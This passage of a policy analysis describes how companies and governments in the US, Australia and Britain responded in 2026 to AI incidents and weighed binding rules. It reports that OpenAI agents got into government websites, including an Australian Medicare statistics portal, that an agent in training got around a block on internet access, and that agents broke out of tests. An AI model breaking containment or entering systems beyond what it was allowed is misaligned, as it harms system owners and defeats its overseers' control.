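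Both companies then slowed some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier training for several weeks.

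No scientific assessment had recommended these pauses, and the companies acted within weeks of the break-ins. But OpenAI was also responding to its own safety framework. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. The company's earlier commitment to the framework may have shaped its response, and the breach probably made that commitment harder to ignore.

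The pauses were also short, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them. It began to release Astra on 3 September. Later that month it paused much more of its work after an agent in training got around a block on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

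Competition limits how long such pauses can last. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step a company could take without its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to match it.

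### Why Washington stayed with voluntary measures

Incidents do not reliably produce binding rules. The US government had more reason than most governments to adopt them, because the companies are American and OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. But in mid-September, Axios reported, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, but no law enforces it. AP reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

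The accord closely follows the policy Trump had before the breach. His executive order of 2 June set up a scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. As Tanner and colleagues note, the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. The summer's incidents may explain why Trump wanted an agreement in September, but he still kept it voluntary.

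His administration did not oppose every restriction, though. At the UN panel's launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera noted that the US government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's newest models and restored them only the night before. The government could evidently act against a particular product without general rules, let alone a scientific consensus.

*United States*, Tam's overview of American rules for AI developers, reports that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but that none had become law by late November. Some states have gone further. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will require yearly independent audits, which California dropped. On 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation on safety standards, continuing oversight and emergencies. *Newsom Pitches Calif.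 As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state wants to close a "gap" in federal oversight, so federal inaction can also prompt a state to act.

Voters may eventually matter more than reports or incidents. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who supports stronger AI rules, argues that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, though he does not directly measure how many votes the issue moved. He also cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But to override a veto, a bill needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican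 representatives.

### Australia's rules after an intrusion

Australia reacted very differently to a similar incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November 2026, it published and accepted the review's 18 recommendations and announced that it would legislate mandatory protections.

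According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies with the most advanced models would have to keep them secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of which companies it would cover, so much of the proposal is still open to lobbying. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and most of its maximum fine at a similar stage.

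The intrusion probably explains the timing of Australia's plan better than any report does, since all governments had received the UN panel's report on 1 July and most did not announce new laws. It does not explain the plan's contents, because a breached health website gives officials no specific reason to require published safety frameworks or independent evaluation. Those requirements closely resemble SB 53 and the measures that Casper and colleagues had listed in 2025. The incident seems to have created demand for rules that researchers and earlier laws had already outlined.

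The American response shows that such a list is not enough. Officials in Washington could read the same research, and OpenAI's agents had reached their websites too, but the president opposed binding rules.

### Britain's mixture of reasons

Britain helped create the International AI Safety Report, still helps run it, and has had privileged access to its assessment for more than two years. Yet in October 2026 the British government had not agreed on how far AI rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

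On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified missing safeguards, including a legal power to examine models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous development. The committee argued that AI agents had damaged public trust by breaking out of tests and getting into government systems.

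Less than two weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of parliament that countries must agree to keep humans in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives several reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, and he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. From these conversations he concluded that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also mentioned an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The investigation was unfinished, but he said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

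Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Other governments have not yet agreed to it. His government also plans to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would be binding, but it would mainly regulate organisations that attackers target rather than companies that build advanced AI.

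Of the reasons Burnham gave, the institute's briefing comes closest to a scientific assessment. It had one particular reader, unlike the international reports. Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter, which will let others check the warning. But the institute also helps to run the Safety Report, so nobody can say how much of its warning came from that work rather than from the events of the summer.
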